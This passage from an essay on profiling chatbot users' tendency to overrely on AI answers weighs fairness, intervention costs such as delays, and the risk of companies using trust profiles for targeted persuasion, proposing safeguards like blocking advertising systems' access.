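One reply is that the system does not need to keep the information. An interface could detect that a user has pasted four paragraphs, offer to check them, and then delete the record. It could also show sources whenever the model's confidence is low, regardless of who is asking. That approach requires no profile and would reach users whom a profile would miss, but it would treat users who should give the advice more consideration the same as users who should question it more.

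Profiling also means treating people differently. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the same advice came with supporting reasons for some people, opposing reasons for others and no explanation for the rest. Some interventions proposed in the behavioral study are more intrusive, such as limiting how fast a person can scroll. If older people or people with less education tend to score higher on a questionnaire, they may face more delays even when they use the chatbot well. Our calculation suggests that most people flagged would not be among those who overrely most.

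Treating everyone the same also has unequal effects, since a general warning may help someone who accepts every answer but harm someone who already rejects too many right ones. Treating users differently is easier to justify when a mistake in the profile does little harm. An unnecessary link to a source barely bothers a user, but an unnecessary 15-second wait on every question soon becomes a burden. Letting users turn the help off would reduce the harm further, although the most trusting users might be the first to turn it off.

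The most serious objection is that a company could use the same profile to find people who accept answers without checking and target them with a product or a political message. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponent. Other results suggest personal information is less powerful. In *Personalized to Persuade*, for example, tailoring alone made a neutral assistant less persuasive. But that experiment tailored explanations to people's jobs and hobbies, not to their willingness to believe the assistant.

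Srinivasan and Thomason reject using such profiles for manipulation and say that designers should tell users when an assistant is modeling their trust. Disclosure makes abuse easier to challenge, but users can't easily see whether the company is also using the profile to sell things. A stricter safeguard would block the company's advertising and sales systems from accessing the profile and let outside auditors check that they remain blocked. Companies are less likely to adopt this safeguard voluntarily because they would lose some of the profile's commercial value.
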